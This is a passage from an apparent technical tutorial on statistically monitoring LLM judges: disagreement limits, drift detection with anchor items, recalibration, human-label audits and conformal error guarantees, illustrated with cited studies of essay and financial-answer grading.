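A 5–0 result against 0–5 means the judges really do differ on the item. A 4–1 result against 1–4 could easily come from two judges that both find the item borderline, even though their majority verdicts are opposite. Three runs per judge would be too few, since even the most extreme result, 3–0 against 0–3, has a p-value of 0.10.

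The original verdicts should not count towards the five runs, because the evaluator chose the item based on them. The runs also need a temperature above zero and no caching, because five identical replies give no more information than one. A stricter test uses a different prompt wording for each run.

False alarms are rare. Even if both judges pass an item half the time, the test gives a p below 0.05 only about 2% of the time. Missed differences are common, however. If A passes an item 90% of the time and B 20%, five runs per judge give a p below 0.05 only 54% of the time, and ten runs per judge do so 84% of the time. An unclear result is therefore a reason to treat the item as borderline or run the judges more times, not to conclude that they agree. Yagubyan found that one judge needed 11 runs on average on closely matched pairs of responses, and 15 on the most variable pairs, for its majority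 verdict to match its verdict over 50 runs with 95% probability.

Verdicts have no third zone, because two judges that consistently give opposite verdicts can't get any further apart. You therefore can't tell from a 5–0 against 0–5 result whether the disagreement is unusual for the pair. Whether to review it depends only on the cost rule.

### An unusual gap need not be an error

The main objection to all these limits is that they measure how surprising a gap is, while the evaluator wants to know whether a score is wrong. The gap between Claude and Gemini on bar essay C10 is unusual enough to make the essay worth reading, but Claude's 7 may be right, Gemini's 4 may be right, or the marking regulation may support both. The laboratory standard classes an excessive difference and every measurement behind it as "suspect", and leaves the cause to an investigation. An item flag means only that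 the gap is larger than this pair of judges usually produces on items like those in the pilot.

The stronger objection is that an ordinary gap may well contain an error. Suppose the evaluator replaces one judge and the two interaction components double. The limit rises from 1.60 to 2.07, so a gap of 1.8 that used to go to a reviewer now counts as normal. The judges disagree more, but the rule still flags 5% of items because the limit is calculated from the pair's own disagreement, however large that is.

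The evaluator therefore needs a second number, which the pilot does not provide: the largest gap between judges that is acceptable for the way the scores will be used. Bland and Altman call this a question of judgment and advise settling it before the comparison. Vaz and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine between the smallest change an instrument can detect and the smallest change that matters to a patient. If the first is larger, measurement error can hide a real improvement. A team that can accept gaps of two points has no reason to review a gap of 1.7. If a team can accept gaps of only one point, the tutorial's judges exceed its limit on about 22% of items. Flagging the worst 5% would leave most of those gaps in place, so the team should average over more wordings or choose different judges before it sets any flag.

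## Set alarms for a judge, a prompt or a batch

An item flag compares one gap with the usual gaps, so it misses a change that is small on every item. If a provider updates a judge and its scores on a five-point scale fall by 0.2, almost no single gap will look unusual, but the pass rate may move by several percentage points. A batch alarm therefore has to use averages and counts over many items.

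### Test for a severity offset

For numeric scores, the standard check is the paired t-test. The evaluator subtracts one judge's score from the other's on each of $n$ items and divides the mean gap by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. With more than about 30 items, a $t$ beyond ±2 would occur only about 5% of the time if the judges were equally severe. In the simulated tutorial data, the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.82, so with 200 items an average gap of 0.12 is already significant. Both judges have to score the same items. If each scored a different 200, differences between the items would double the standard error, and the evaluator would need more than four times as many.

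For pass/fail verdicts, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the judges disagree. If the judges are equally strict, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the earlier invented batch of 1,000 responses, judge A alone said "unsafe" 30 times and judge B alone said it 30 times, so there is no sign of an offset. If the split had been 45 to 15, the test statistic would be

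$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{45 - 15}{\sqrt{60}} = 3.9$$

Equally strict judges would produce a split that uneven about one time in 7,000. Percent agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.37 in both cases, so neither would reveal the offset.

The Stuart-Maxwell test does the same for more than two labels. *Psychometric characterization of the obstetric communication assessment tool for medical education* uses it to look for raters who consistently scored higher or lower than others on a four-point scale.

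Yang and colleagues applied McNemar's test to whether each verdict was correct, using only the pairs for which their script could read both judges' replies. This keeps formatting failures from looking like changes in judgment. The evaluator then needs to count unreadable replies separately, because a judge that stops answering in the right format could still pass the test.

### Recalibrate for an offset, review for an interaction

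An offset calls for recalibration because, unlike an interaction, it can be fixed by adding the same constant to every score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports figures that include both an offset and an interaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 1,500 chatbot responses under an ordinary prompt and again under a stricter one, which told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. Scores run from 0 to 1.

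| Criterion | Change in average | Correlation between old and new scores | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.152 | 0.90 | 45% |
| Correctness | −0.120 | 0.88 | 55% |
| Complexity | −0.043 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Verbosity | +0.025 | 0.60 | 71% |

For helpfulness, the new prompt lowered the scores but mostly kept the responses in the same order, so adding 0.15 to each score would undo much of the change. For verbosity, the average hardly moved, but 29% of the scores changed and the order shifted considerably. A test on averages would miss most of that, and adding a constant would not fix it. Part of the verbosity change may be run noise, so the evaluator should rerun the old prompt before attributing the change to the new one.

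If the disagreement is reproducible and goes both ways, the next step is to sort the disputed items by type and read some from the largest group. Often the rubric will need another sentence because it doesn't cover something, as the Thai regulation didn't cover missing citations.

### A limit for the disagreement rate

Because an offset test can miss a rise in disagreement that goes equally in both directions, the evaluator should also track the disagreement rate. Factories do this for defective parts with a p-chart. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* puts the limits three standard errors either side of the usual rate $p$:

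$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose two judges disagreed on 8% of items in the pilot and the new batch has 400 items. The expected number of disagreements is 32 and the standard deviation is 5.4, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the expected number, is 32 + 16.3 = 48.3. The alarm goes off at 49 or more disagreements.

*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives a false alarm rate of about one in 370 points for limits of this kind when the data are normal. For high-side alarms alone, the exact binomial distribution predicts that about one ordinary batch in 500 would reach 49. The average number of batches before a true alarm is one divided by the chance of an alarm in each batch. If disagreement rises to 12%, nearly half of all batches reach 49, so the average wait is about two batches. If disagreement rises only to 10%, the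 wait is about 12 batches.

A count of 15 or fewer is also outside the limits and worth checking. Judges rarely improve suddenly, but a script can start giving both the same default verdict. For example, Yang and colleagues' debate experiment recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for response A.

The formula works badly when disagreements are rare. With a disagreement rate of 1% and a batch of 100 items, it sets the alarm at four disagreements, which about one ordinary batch in 54 would reach. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the documentation for a statistics package, gives the alternative of choosing a false-alarm rate first and calculating the limit from it. A false-alarm rate of about 0.3% would set the alarm at five disagreements.

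The pilot's 8% is uncertain. In a pilot of 200 items it amounts to 16 disagreements, and the true rate could easily be 10%. In that case about one ordinary batch in 12 would set off the alarm. It makes sense to recalculate the first limit from the first twenty or so batches in which nobody finds a fault.

### Why clustered items need a higher limit

The limit of 49 assumes that the 400 items are independent. They usually aren't, because evaluators often collect many responses to each source prompt (the question put to the systems under test). If a source prompt is ambiguous, the judges may disagree on half of the responses to it, so a batch that includes two or three such prompts will have many more disagreements than usual.

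The intra-cluster correlation measures how strongly disagreements bunch together in this way. It is the share of the variance in disagreement that lies between source prompts. With $m$ responses per source prompt and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the count grows by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 responses per source prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard deviation rises from 5.4 to 9.2 and the limit rises to 59.7, so the alarm should go off at 60. A team that kept the limit of 49 would get a false alarm on about one batch in 20. Even with this low correlation, the 400 items provide only as much information about the disagreement rate as 138 independent ones.

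Two responses to each of 200 source prompts would bring the alarm back down to 50, so collecting more source prompts is better than collecting more responses to each. The offset tests need a similar correction. The simplest is to average the gaps within each source prompt and run the t-test on those averages.

Whole batches can also vary for reasons unrelated to the judges, such as a run of harder questions. The formula leaves out this variation, which matters more as batches grow. For 10,000 items it gives limits of 7.2% and 8.8%, and an ordinary change in the mix of questions could breach them every week. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* describes this problem in emergency departments, where the number of patients is so large that many points fall outside very tight limits. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, recalls that engineers at the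 manufacturer Western Electric knew about the problem in the 1950s. They treated each batch's rate as a single measurement and set the limits from how much it varied between batches. Laney considers this only a partial solution because it can be biased when batch sizes vary a lot. A team with fixed batch sizes can use it safely once it has enough past batches.

### Checking again and again

When the judges don't change, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. A team that runs it every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one. The limit of three standard errors is stricter for this reason, but a team that charts ten pairs of judges every working day would still see about seven false alarms a year.

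When the number of tests is fixed, the evaluator can correct for it. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests on successive versions of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges and used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Only two differences remained significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

Teams that monitor a live product check the results after every new score, so they have no fixed number of tests. Li simulated this with real judge scores in streams of 1,200 responses. When nothing had changed, a rolling-window z-test repeated after every score gave a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

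Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The evaluator keeps a small set of items with human scores, called anchors, and has the judge regrade them regularly. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the judge's score and the human score on the $i$-th regrading, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the average gap before monitoring began. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has become harsher, so the total after $n$ regradings is

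$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[1 + \lambda_i (q - g_i)\right]$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, each bet is fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often the evaluator looks. Li ran ten such bets at once, one in each direction for five criteria, so an overall false-alarm rate of 10% required the money to reach 100. This method gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

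### Find out which judge moved

A rise in disagreement between two judges shows that something changed, but it could be either judge, the items, or the systems that wrote them. Occasionally the disagreement rate alone can show that a judge is performing below standard. If each item has one correct verdict, at least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so two judges that are each right at least 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of items. If they disagree on 25%, at least one of them is right less than 90% of the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning for cases where the correct answers are unknown. The method can prove that a judge has failed but not which one, and it cannot detect a failure when both judges make the same mistakes.

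Because the anchors' text never changes, a shift in a judge's scores on them has to come from the judge configuration. More regradings let the evaluator detect smaller shifts. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each stream, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 responses, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors and one regrading per five responses, it detected the change in all 60, though two of those alarms may have been false. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 streams with the larger anchor set.

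Too few regradings can also make a change in the judge look like a drop in product quality. Li ran a second monitor on the same judge's scores to detect falling product quality. When the judge became much harsher and regradings were sparse, the quality monitor went off first, and the procedure attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams. With frequent regradings, it never made this error on that dataset. A team that sees its scores fall should therefore check the anchors before rolling back a product.

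### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli's study of essay grading is the fullest test of these ideas on real judges. All twelve judges graded the 977 Portuguese essays described earlier, and eleven also graded 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the work, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460. All the Anthropic judges now have successors.

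The 219-point spread in the judges' severity on the Portuguese essays was the second-largest source of variance in the total scores. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar and did not reveal this spread.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity offset) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% |
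| Topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge × topic | 245 | 1.0% |

The offset and the judge-by-essay interaction are nearly the same size, so a team using these judges would need both remedies.

On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while the two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap between judges and people, because the extremes of eleven judges tend to be further apart than two people. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

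Rewording the instructions, as described earlier, changed the judges' severity ranking much more in English than in Portuguese. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores also changed severity, by up to 0.8 of a standard deviation of the human scores, in different directions for different judges. It is therefore unsafe to reuse an offset measured under one prompt with another.

#### Five version changes

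Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. The last column gives the change in weighted kappa with the human scores.

| Change | Shift in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
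| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences at random and recorded the largest shift across all the pairs each time. Every real shift was bigger than 99% of these. The direction was unpredictable even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. All the models ran on one company's platform, so the platform's software may have caused some of the shifts.

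#### The null results

Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would change severity but not agreement, so anyone who watched only agreement would miss the changes. Instead, agreement changed in four of the five cases, and the fifth was inconclusive.

A second prediction was that correcting for severity would reorder the judges when ranked by agreement with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 in kappa, below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only reversals of about 0.11 or more, so smaller real ones remain possible.

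Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that LLM judges were slightly more prone than trained people to the halo effect, where a grader's overall impression of an essay influences the scores for separate criteria. When Sunkavalli then had judges and people score the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

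### "No significant shift" is not "equivalent"

A non-significant test is only weak evidence that agreement hasn't changed. For the move from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval for the change in agreement, −0.013 to 0.030, includes zero, so the shift is not significant. But Sunkavalli had decided in advance that only changes smaller than 0.02 would count as equivalent, and the interval extends past that limit, so the data are compatible with both no change and a change that matters.

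To show equivalence, the evaluator chooses a margin beforehand and checks that the whole 90% interval lies inside it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge of the margin. An interval of −0.010 to 0.012 would pass. The interval for Opus is −0.021 to −0.001. Agreement almost certainly fell, but the interval extends only 0.001 past the margin, so the fall is probably too small to matter. With enough items, a shift can be statistically significant and still pass the equivalence test.

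Small samples make this confusion dangerous. If the gaps between two versions have a standard deviation of 100 points, 12 anchors give a 90% interval of about 52 points either way, so a team could find no significant shift after a 50-point drop. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their nine comparisons of successive MiniMax releases, but they do not conclude that the releases are the same. Their smallest comparison had 419 pairs. If exactly one of the two judges was right on 15% of those pairs, the 90% interval would be about 3 percentage points either way.

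### Size the anchor set to the smallest shift that matters

The evaluator first needs to decide which shift is too big to accept, and the pilot scores can help. If adding 20 points to every score would change 3% of pass/fail decisions, and the team can tolerate 3%, then 20 points is the smallest shift that matters. To detect a shift of $\delta$ with 90% probability in a test at the 5% level, the number of anchors is roughly

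$$n \approx \frac{10.5\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps between the old and new scores. In Sunkavalli's five comparisons, $s$ ranged from 47 to 104 points.

| Smallest shift that matters | Anchors if $s$ = 50 | Anchors if $s$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 13 | 45 |
| 20 points | 70 | 260 |
| 10 points | 260 | 1,050 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many anchors. The number needed to detect a shift of $\delta$ is about enough to show equivalence within $\delta$ when nothing has changed. A team that tests every week at a stricter significance level of 0.1% needs about twice as many.

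Sunkavalli tried this by drawing random sets of anchors from the existing scores. With 20 essays, a paired t-test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Opus, took about 100 essays. Each essay's score was an average of three runs, so 20 anchors meant 60 calls per version. A team that makes one call per anchor would need more essays. Tracking agreement with the human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected Sonnet's 133-point drop 77% of the time, and it didn't show the size or direction of the shift.

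#### Choosing the anchors

Picking equal numbers of anchors at each score can make a judge appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 items, and a rerun changes 60 passes to fails and 60 fails to passes, so the pass rate stays at 80%. If 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails are the anchors, about 7 or 8 of the passes become fails on the rerun, but about 30 of the fails become passes, because fails are rarer and a larger share of them were due to chance. The pass rate on the anchors rises from 50% to 61%, and McNemar's test gives a highly significant result.

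Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, calculated that this kind of selection distorts both the t-test and the rate of exact agreement, for scoring engines as well as people. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated it on a large scale. The paired t-test gave far too many false alarms when the anchors were balanced across the old scores, and about the right number when they followed the ordinary distribution of scores. For balanced anchors, they propose grouping the items by old score and, within each group, comparing the new scores with second scores from the original raters.

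A simpler version is possible with LLM judges. After picking the anchors, the evaluator can regrade them all with the old configuration, and should use only the new scores as the baseline. The regrading has to happen before the provider withdraws the old model.

### What recalibration leaves behind

After an alarm, the evaluator can use human-scored anchors to estimate the judge's offset, then subtract it. Sunkavalli tested this on 400 essays not used in the calibration.

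| Correction | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Subtract the average offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scale, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores, 100 anchors | 178 |

Ten anchors provided most of the benefit, and the most flexible method did worse than simple subtraction because it fitted chance patterns in the sample. A typical error of about 160 remains because subtracting an offset does not reduce disagreement over particular essays. Some of that error also comes from the human scores.

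Recalibration after a version change worked well on averages. Without it, a team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen a false 133-point drop in writing quality. Recalibrating each version on 100 essays reduced that drop to 0.1 points on average, although any single recalibration could be off by about 13 points.

The results at the pass mark of 600 were worse. Recalibrating Nova Lite on 100 essays cut its wrong fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised its wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone. On one of the English sets, with one trained person's scores as the standard, uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of essays, while the other trained person wrongly failed 4%.

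The evaluator also has to calibrate the figure that the team will use. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Ratings were on a nine-point scale, and 7 or more meant acceptable. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges accepted from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted 78.4% because its scores bunched just above the cutoff. Calibrating the judges' average scores and then applying the cutoff still left a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the share accepted. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

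Lyu and Thompson got an error about as small as that last figure by ignoring the judges and giving every response the same probability, estimated from the workers' ratings. Matching the overall pass rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Even after calibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the remaining variance is disagreement among the workers.

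## Check the thresholds against human labels

The single-item limits show which gaps are unusual, but not how often an unusual gap means that a score is wrong. The pilot includes no scores known to be correct, so the evaluator has to get some from people.

### Label items from every level of disagreement

Sampling each level of disagreement at its own rate, and recording the rates, works better than labelling only the flagged items or a random sample. Labelling only the flagged items would show how many flags are justified, but not how many errors the rule misses. If the rule flags 5% of items, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 flagged ones, which would give only a rough estimate of how many flags are justified.

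Here is an invented batch of 10,000 items, divided at the simulated tutorial's two limits. An error is a result on the opposite side of the pass mark from the human label.

| Gap | Items | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated errors in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.91 | 7,350 | 150 | 3 | 2% (0.4% to 6%) | 147 |
| 0.91 to 1.60 | 2,150 | 150 | 9 | 6% (3% to 11%) | 129 |
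| Over 1.60 | 500 | 100 | 16 | 16% (9% to 25%) | 80 |

The last column multiplies each error rate by the number of items in its row. It adds up to 356 errors, or 3.6% of the batch. Dividing the 28 errors found by the 400 labels would overestimate the error rate at 7%, because disputed items are much more common in the sample than in the batch.

At the earlier prices of 2 per review and 20 per error, the cost rule sets the cutoff at a 10% error rate, so the team should review only the gaps over 1.60. That costs 1,000 and prevents about 80 errors worth 1,600. It misses more than three quarters of the errors, but catching the rest by reviewing smaller gaps would cost more than it saves. Reviewing the middle row as well, for example, would cost another 4,300 and save only 2,580.

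The labellers should not see the judges' scores or know which items the rule flagged, since they may look harder for faults in items they know are disputed. The evaluator should also confirm the threshold on separate data, because the threshold that does best on one sample does so partly by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used 500 labelled comparisons of summaries to pick the loosest confidence threshold at which GPT-4-turbo disagreed with people on fewer than 10% of the verdicts it kept. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, thresholds chosen this way met the 10% target on new items only 47.5% of the time.

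The remedy is to fix the threshold and then label a fresh sample from a later batch. A modest sample still gives only a rough check. If 6 of 200 unflagged items are errors, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 6%.

### A worked case: two judges of financial answers

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure in studying how compressing a language model affects its answers to financial questions. Two judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, marked 3,000 of the answers right or wrong and agreed on 91.6% of them (kappa 0.76). One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers the judges disagreed on and a sample of 252 they agreed on, without seeing the verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer.

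The human sided with DeepSeek on about three in five disputed answers. With the two groups weighted by their true sizes, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. These percentages are precise enough to recover the approximate counts.

| | Answers | Labelled | DeepSeek wrong | Claude wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 252 | 252 | 105 | 147 |
| Judges agree | 2,748 | 252 | 14 | 14 |
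| Weighted total | 3,000 | 504 | 258 (8.6%) | 300 (10.0%) |

A DeepSeek verdict is wrong about 42% of the time when Claude disagrees with it and 5.6% of the time when Claude agrees. With a 10% cutoff for the chance of error, a team should review only the 252 disputed answers, which would cost 504 and prevent about 105 errors worth 2,100. If an error cost 50, the cutoff would fall to 4% and every answer would be worth reviewing. Claude made the same mistake in about 153 of DeepSeek's 258 errors, so no disagreement threshold can catch them.

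Without the weights, DeepSeek would appear to be right on only 76% of answers. Only the disputed answers can show which judge is better, because the two judges make identical errors where they agree. A random sample of 504 answers would have included about 42 disputed ones, too few to tell a 58% share from an even split.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83 between DeepSeek and the human, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The kappa of 0.76 between the judges implies that roughly 77% of verdicts fell into one category. With that split, a 91.4% match gives a kappa of about 0.75, so the percentages are safer to rely on.

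DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Ye and colleagues reported DeepSeek's scores because they were stricter and closer to the human's. When they rescored everything with Claude, accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the compression methods' calibration data remained significant in the same direction. All of this depends on one person's labels, and nobody measured how often a second person would have disagreed.

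### Rules that promise an error rate

Several methods use a labelled sample to formally guarantee that at most a chosen share of the verdicts the judge keeps will be wrong. The other items go to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung and colleagues start with a very strict threshold on the judge's confidence, such as 0.999. They count the errors among the labelled items above it and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If this rate is below the target, they lower the threshold slightly and repeat, and they use the last threshold that passes. With a 10% target and 90% confidence, at most five of 100 items above the threshold can be errors. Items below a cheap judge's threshold go to a more expensive judge, which has its own threshold. The cascade they tested ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo.

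Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep a running balance instead. For a target error rate $\alpha$, each correct verdict above the limit earns $\alpha$ and each wrong one costs $1-\alpha$. The method picks the loosest limit that leaves a balance of at least 1, which means that the number of errors $e$ among $n$ kept items must satisfy

$$e \le \alpha n - 1$$

With a 10% target, 100 kept items can include nine errors. The spare 1 allows for the worst that one new item could do.

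The two rules allow different numbers of errors because they guarantee different things. Under Jung and colleagues' rule, at least 90% of teams that label a sample and set a limit will get an error rate below the target. Under SCOPE, the error rate is below the target on average over all such teams, so any one team could easily end up above it. A team that will calibrate only once should prefer Jung and colleagues' rule, even though it keeps fewer verdicts.

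The methods also measure confidence differently. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times with different sets of example ratings, to imitate five annotators, and average the results. SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%, which SCOPE treats as low confidence.

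| Data | Judges | Target error | Verdicts kept | Result on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Jung and colleagues) | Cascade of three | 10% | 55.7% | Met the target in 90.8% of runs |
| Chatbot Arena (Jung and colleagues) | Cascade of three | 15% | 63.2% | Met the target in 91.0% of runs |
| MT-Bench (SCOPE) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 24.6% | 9.7% wrong on average |
| MT-Bench (SCOPE) | Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 54.3% | 9.8% wrong on average |
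| RewardBench (SCOPE) | Qwen2.5-32B | 10% | 98.3% | 9.8% wrong on average |

All of these judges are now old, and better ones would keep more of their verdicts. The last row shows how much the share kept depends on the judge's starting accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 12% of the RewardBench pairs before filtering, so it had to discard very few verdicts. Weaker judges lose most of their verdicts under strict targets. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B kept 1.8% and Llama kept 7.2%.

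#### What breaks the promise

Both guarantees require the labelled and new items to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mixture and nothing distinguishes the two groups. A new prompt, a judge update or a different kind of question can break this condition. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on responses from some models and applying the limits to responses from others, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, by contrast, unusually easy labelled items produced a limit that failed on the rest. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies judges under changing conditions, cites evidence that such guarantees fail after a shift unless someone rechecks them.

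The guarantee also covers only the average over all kept items. Suppose 5% of them are in Thai and the judge gets 60% of those wrong. If it gets 7% of the others wrong, the overall error rate is 9.7%, so the 10% guarantee holds even though the judge gets most of the Thai items wrong. SCOPE's tests left out every pair that people called a tie, so its figures don't apply to traffic that contains ties.

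SCOPE also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each verdict, which many providers don't supply. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the same requirement, but it evaluates uncertain items a second way before abstaining, so it keeps more verdicts under the same type of bound.

An evaluator with two judges can get around this because Jung and colleagues' procedure works with any signal that tends to rise as errors become rarer. The evaluator can use the gap between the judges instead of the confidence value, starting with the smallest gaps and widening the limit. The financial answers show the simplest version. There were 14 errors among the 252 agreed answers, so the error rate on agreed answers is below about 8% with 90% confidence. A team with a 10% target could accept every agreed verdict without review, but a team with a 5% target could not.

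#### Intervals for numeric scores

When judges give scores rather than verdicts, conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the human score a chosen share of the time, $1-\alpha$. In the simplest version, the evaluator has the judge score $n$ human-labelled items, sorts the absolute gaps between the judge's scores and the human ones from smallest to largest, and takes the gap in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 200 items and a 90% target, that is the 181st smallest. The range for a new item is the judge's score plus or minus that gap. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the width of such ranges to measure the judge's uncertainty, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) builds them from several judges. Both methods require exchangeable items but not a normal distribution.

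A range is useful near a pass mark because an item needs review only if its range includes the mark, but wide ranges leave many items to review. Sunkavalli's essay judges had a typical error of about 160 points out of 1,000 after calibration. If those errors are roughly normal, a 90% range is about 260 points either way, so with a pass mark of 600 a person would have to read every essay that scored between about 340 and 860.

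### Confidence or disagreement

An evaluator can use one judge's confidence or the disagreement between judges to find likely errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compared several such signals on panels of 5 to 17 judges. They ranked items by each signal and measured how often the panel's majority was wrong on the half ranked safest.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half by vote split | Safest half by judges' probabilities | Safest half by combined score |
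|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 19.4% | 12.9% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0% | 9.8% | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 31.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

Of the two simple signals, the vote split did better on two benchmarks and the judges' probabilities on three, although the last two rows rest on only 83 and 40 test items. The combined score did best on every benchmark. It adds two things to the panel's overall uncertainty: whether a judge's probability fits what the other judges would predict for that item, and how much the verdict changes when the evaluator swaps the order of the responses or rewords the rubric. The score needs no labels, but it only ranks the items. The half it ranked safest still had an error rate of between 6% and 24%,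 and finding the actual rate requires labels.

The same confidence level also means something different for each judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that when the cheap judge JEV was at least 90% confident, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% against 94.4% on 3,744 items). JEV was that confident in only 12% to 21% of its errors on preferences, compared with 25% to 41% for GPT-6. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore let through a larger share of the mistakes made by GPT-6, the stronger judge. JEV's confidence was a worse guide on pairs that used style to mislead the judge.

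A judge's probabilities predict whether its verdict is correct better than its stated confidence does. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Badshah and colleagues' twelve comparisons, stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, while the two-order probabilities scored between 0.69 and 0.82.

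Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was more confident when its predictions were worse. The model read descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when it had no information about a die and made large errors, but was 15 when it had a detailed description and its predictions were almost perfect.

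### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

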